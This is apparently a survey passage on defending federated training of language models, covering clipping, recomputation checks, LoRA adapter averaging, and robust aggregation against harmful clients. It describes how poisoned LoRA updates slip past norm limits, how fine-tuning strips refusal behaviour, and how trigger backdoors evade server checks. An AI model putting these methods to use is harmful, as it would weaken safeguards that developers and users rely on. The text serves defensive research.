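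Gauntlet's scores and the published benchmarks don't show that the model is free of backdoors. Gauntlet scores clients by the loss on ordinary text, which a backdoor barely changes, and the benchmarks test only ordinary ability. A client that did its assigned work and also planted a backdoor could have earned a good rating. The project had about 17 clients contributing to each round, which makes it similar to the small groups of organisations in which clipping gives the weakest protection against backdoors.

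The two runs also can't show whether the scaling or the scoring kept training on course, because both protections operated throughout and the number of attackers is unknown. There may have been few, since clients earned money for useful work and each fake client in the larger run would have needed expensive hardware or a convincing copy of someone else's update. To separate the effects, the organisers would have to repeat the training at a smaller scale with known attackers and switch off one protection at a time.

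*Covenant-72B* also depended on human supervision. When progress stalled late in the run, the organisers lowered the learning rate.

*Agora* (2026) describes a later system that lets owners of consumer graphics cards take part in training. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centralised run even though machines kept failing. This result is encouraging for reliability, but a machine that drops out is easier to handle than a client that sends plausible but harmful updates.

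### Checking work by repeating it

An earlier design, described in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021), can detect harmful updates that leave the loss unchanged, and it needs no trusted server. Each client combines one section of everyone's gradients, using centred clipping to limit large deviations. Small deviations could still add up over time, so in every step a few randomly chosen clients recompute other clients' gradients to check them instead of training.

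This is possible because the training data are public and a known random seed determines which examples each client uses. Before anyone learns which clients will be checked, each client publishes a hash of its gradient, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient does. If a checker reports a mismatch, all clients repeat the calculation and ban either the checker or the client it checked, whichever was wrong. A separate test lets clients verify that the others did the clipping correctly.

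Suppose one of 16 clients is harmful and one random client checks another in each step. Each harmful update has a 1 in 16 chance of being caught, so the attacker can expect to send about 16 before the others ban it, whether it sends them in a row or months apart. This limits the total damage. With clipping alone, the harmful clients in an earlier example moved the model by ten times the clipping limit over 200 rounds. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that training can reach any desired accuracy, but only because all clients draw on the same data, which avoids the error floor that heterogeneity causes.

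In the main experiment, seven of 16 clients trained honestly on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps and then attacked. The honest clients usually banned all seven within another 150 steps. With strong clipping, one checker per step was enough against every attack except the small, steady push, which required two checkers, or an eighth of the computing power. When nobody attacked, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%. The language model ALBERT-large also recovered from attacks by seven of 16 clients, though this test left out small, steady pushes and inner-product manipulation.

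Gauntlet can't use such checks in this form, because it lets clients train on extra text and choose their own settings, and rewards them if the result is better. Repeating the work also takes a lot of computation. Local training for one Covenant-72B round took 20 minutes on at least eight processors, and a checker would need about the same time and hardware. Hashes also match only if the results are identical to the last digit, and results often differ between types of hardware. If clients' data are private, nobody else can repeat the calculation.

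### Averaging the two parts of an adapter

Federated learning with private data usually fine-tunes an already trained language model. To save computation, clients often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, together called an adapter. In an example from *FLoRIST* (2025), W has 8,192 rows and columns, and the shorter side of A and B is 16, so the client trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million.

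Many systems average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which generally gives a different update from averaging the products of A and B. Suppose A and B are single numbers. One client sends 1 for both, and another sends −1 for both. Each client's product is 1, so the average update should be 1. But the average A and the average B are both 0, so the model doesn't change.

Averaging A and B separately combines every client's B with every client's A. With ten clients, there are 100 combinations, but the clients trained only ten of them. *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that the resulting errors often make the model worse. One remedy, FFA-LoRA, keeps A fixed at the same starting value for every client and trains only B. The average is then exact, and clients send half as much data.

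Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that handling the two matrices separately also creates a security gap. Suppose the change to one weight is b₁a₁ + b₂a₂. If one client sends (1, 1) for B and (1, −1) for A, the weight changes by 0. If another client sends (1, 1) for both, it changes by 2. All four vectors have the same length, 1.41, so a limit on the length of each vector treats the two clients alike.

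Dong and colleagues tested an attack that exploits this gap, using two harmful clients out of ten. A limit on the length of updates detected none of the harmful ones, and FoolsGold, which compares clients' updates for similarity, detected 1.2%. A third detector also found none and wrongly flagged about 14% of honest updates.

The effect on the models was smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. The share of answers with explicitly harmful content rose from 1.4% to 6.6% for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, and from 3.1% to 5.1% for one with 33 billion. An increase of "over 800%" refers to one group of topics, where the rate rose from 0.8% to 7.6%. (The text also reports that the attack lowered a text-similarity score for the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.83 to 0.71, but the results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83.)

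They suggest that servers check the product as well, and warn that this gives up some of LoRA's efficiency. The loss can be small, because the server can find the length of BA without computing the whole matrix:

squared length of BA = trace of (BᵀB × AAᵀ)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the *FLoRIST* example, BᵀB and AAᵀ have only 16 rows and columns, so the calculation takes about 4 million multiplications instead of 1 billion. A similar formula gives the distance between two clients' products, so clipping, Krum and the geometric median can all work on products. The server must then average the products or keep A fixed, because averaging A and B separately would bring back combinations that nobody checked.

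Checking the product closes only this gap. An update can have a normal length and direction and still teach the model something harmful.

### Robust rules and safety behaviour

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions on committing a crime. A harmful client can weaken this behaviour by fine-tuning on examples in which the model complies. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested whether robust aggregation prevents this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with ten clients, three of them harmful.

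In one setting, an automatic judge rated 66% of the model's responses to harmful requests as safe without an attack and 26% under attack. With each of six defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, the rate under attack was between 24% and 28%. Across all the settings, none of the defences raised this rate by more than six percentage points over plain averaging, though they raised a cruder measure, based on matching set phrases, by up to 15. Ye and colleagues explain that ordinary and harmful examples both train the model to answer directly and in detail, which makes the resulting updates hard to tell apart.

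The set-up was unusually hard for the defences because the server sampled only three clients per round. As a result, harmful clients were in the majority in 18% of rounds, and no aggregation rule can be expected to work in those rounds. The original Krum also needs at least five clients to tolerate one harmful client.

*PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by having all 15 clients take part in every round. Three of the clients were harmful. The 12 honest clients all held medical questions, all held maths questions or, in the mixed setting, were split six and six. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully after 20 rounds, compared with 1.3% before fine-tuning.

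| Rule | Medical only | Maths only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The two medians barely helped in any setting. DnC, which removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation, worked on medical data but was worse than plain averaging on maths. ClippedClustering clips updates, groups them by direction and averages the largest group. It worked well when all honest clients had the same kind of data, but failed when they didn't.

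DnC may have removed honest clients in the mixed setting. The model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 56.9% before fine-tuning to 52.0% after, while its accuracy on maths improved. Both accuracies improved with ClippedClustering, so its failure needs another explanation.

Repairing the model after training worked much better. After an attack had cut the share of safe responses to 26%, Ye and colleagues had the server fine-tune the final model on 1,000 examples that mixed safe responses to harmful requests with ordinary helpful answers. This raised the share to 84%, above the level without an attack, and the model stayed about as helpful. Li and colleagues used only examples of harmless behaviour and reduced harmful answers to below 10%, but one model's accuracy fell by up to 3% on medical questions and by 20% on maths. Including ordinary answers probably explains part of the difference,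 although the models and tests also differed.

Clients can also help preserve safety during training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, a 2025 paper on the misuse of safety training, each client had 500 examples. The model's safety score was 95 when 3% of them were safety examples and 38.5 when none were. *FedDetox* (2026) instead gives each client a small classifier that screens its data before training. With this filter, a model with no prior safety training gave harmful answers to 15.8% of attempts to provoke them, close to the result with entirely clean data. The filter suits honest clients that unknowingly hold unsafe text, but a malicious client can switch it off.

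Safety backdoors are harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a request contains a trigger. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied two checks that a server can run on each client's model. One rejects models that do badly on the intended task, and the other sends each model harmful requests and looks for harmful answers. Both checks worked against simple attacks, but a single participant could still plant a trigger in three widely used safety-aligned models without lowering their performance on the task. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the checks detected it 7% of the time.

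Ye et al. and Li et al. repaired models that answered harmful requests openly, so their success doesn't show that the same fine-tuning would remove a hidden trigger. In the image experiments of *Hammer and Anvil*, fine-tuning alone failed against one adaptive client.
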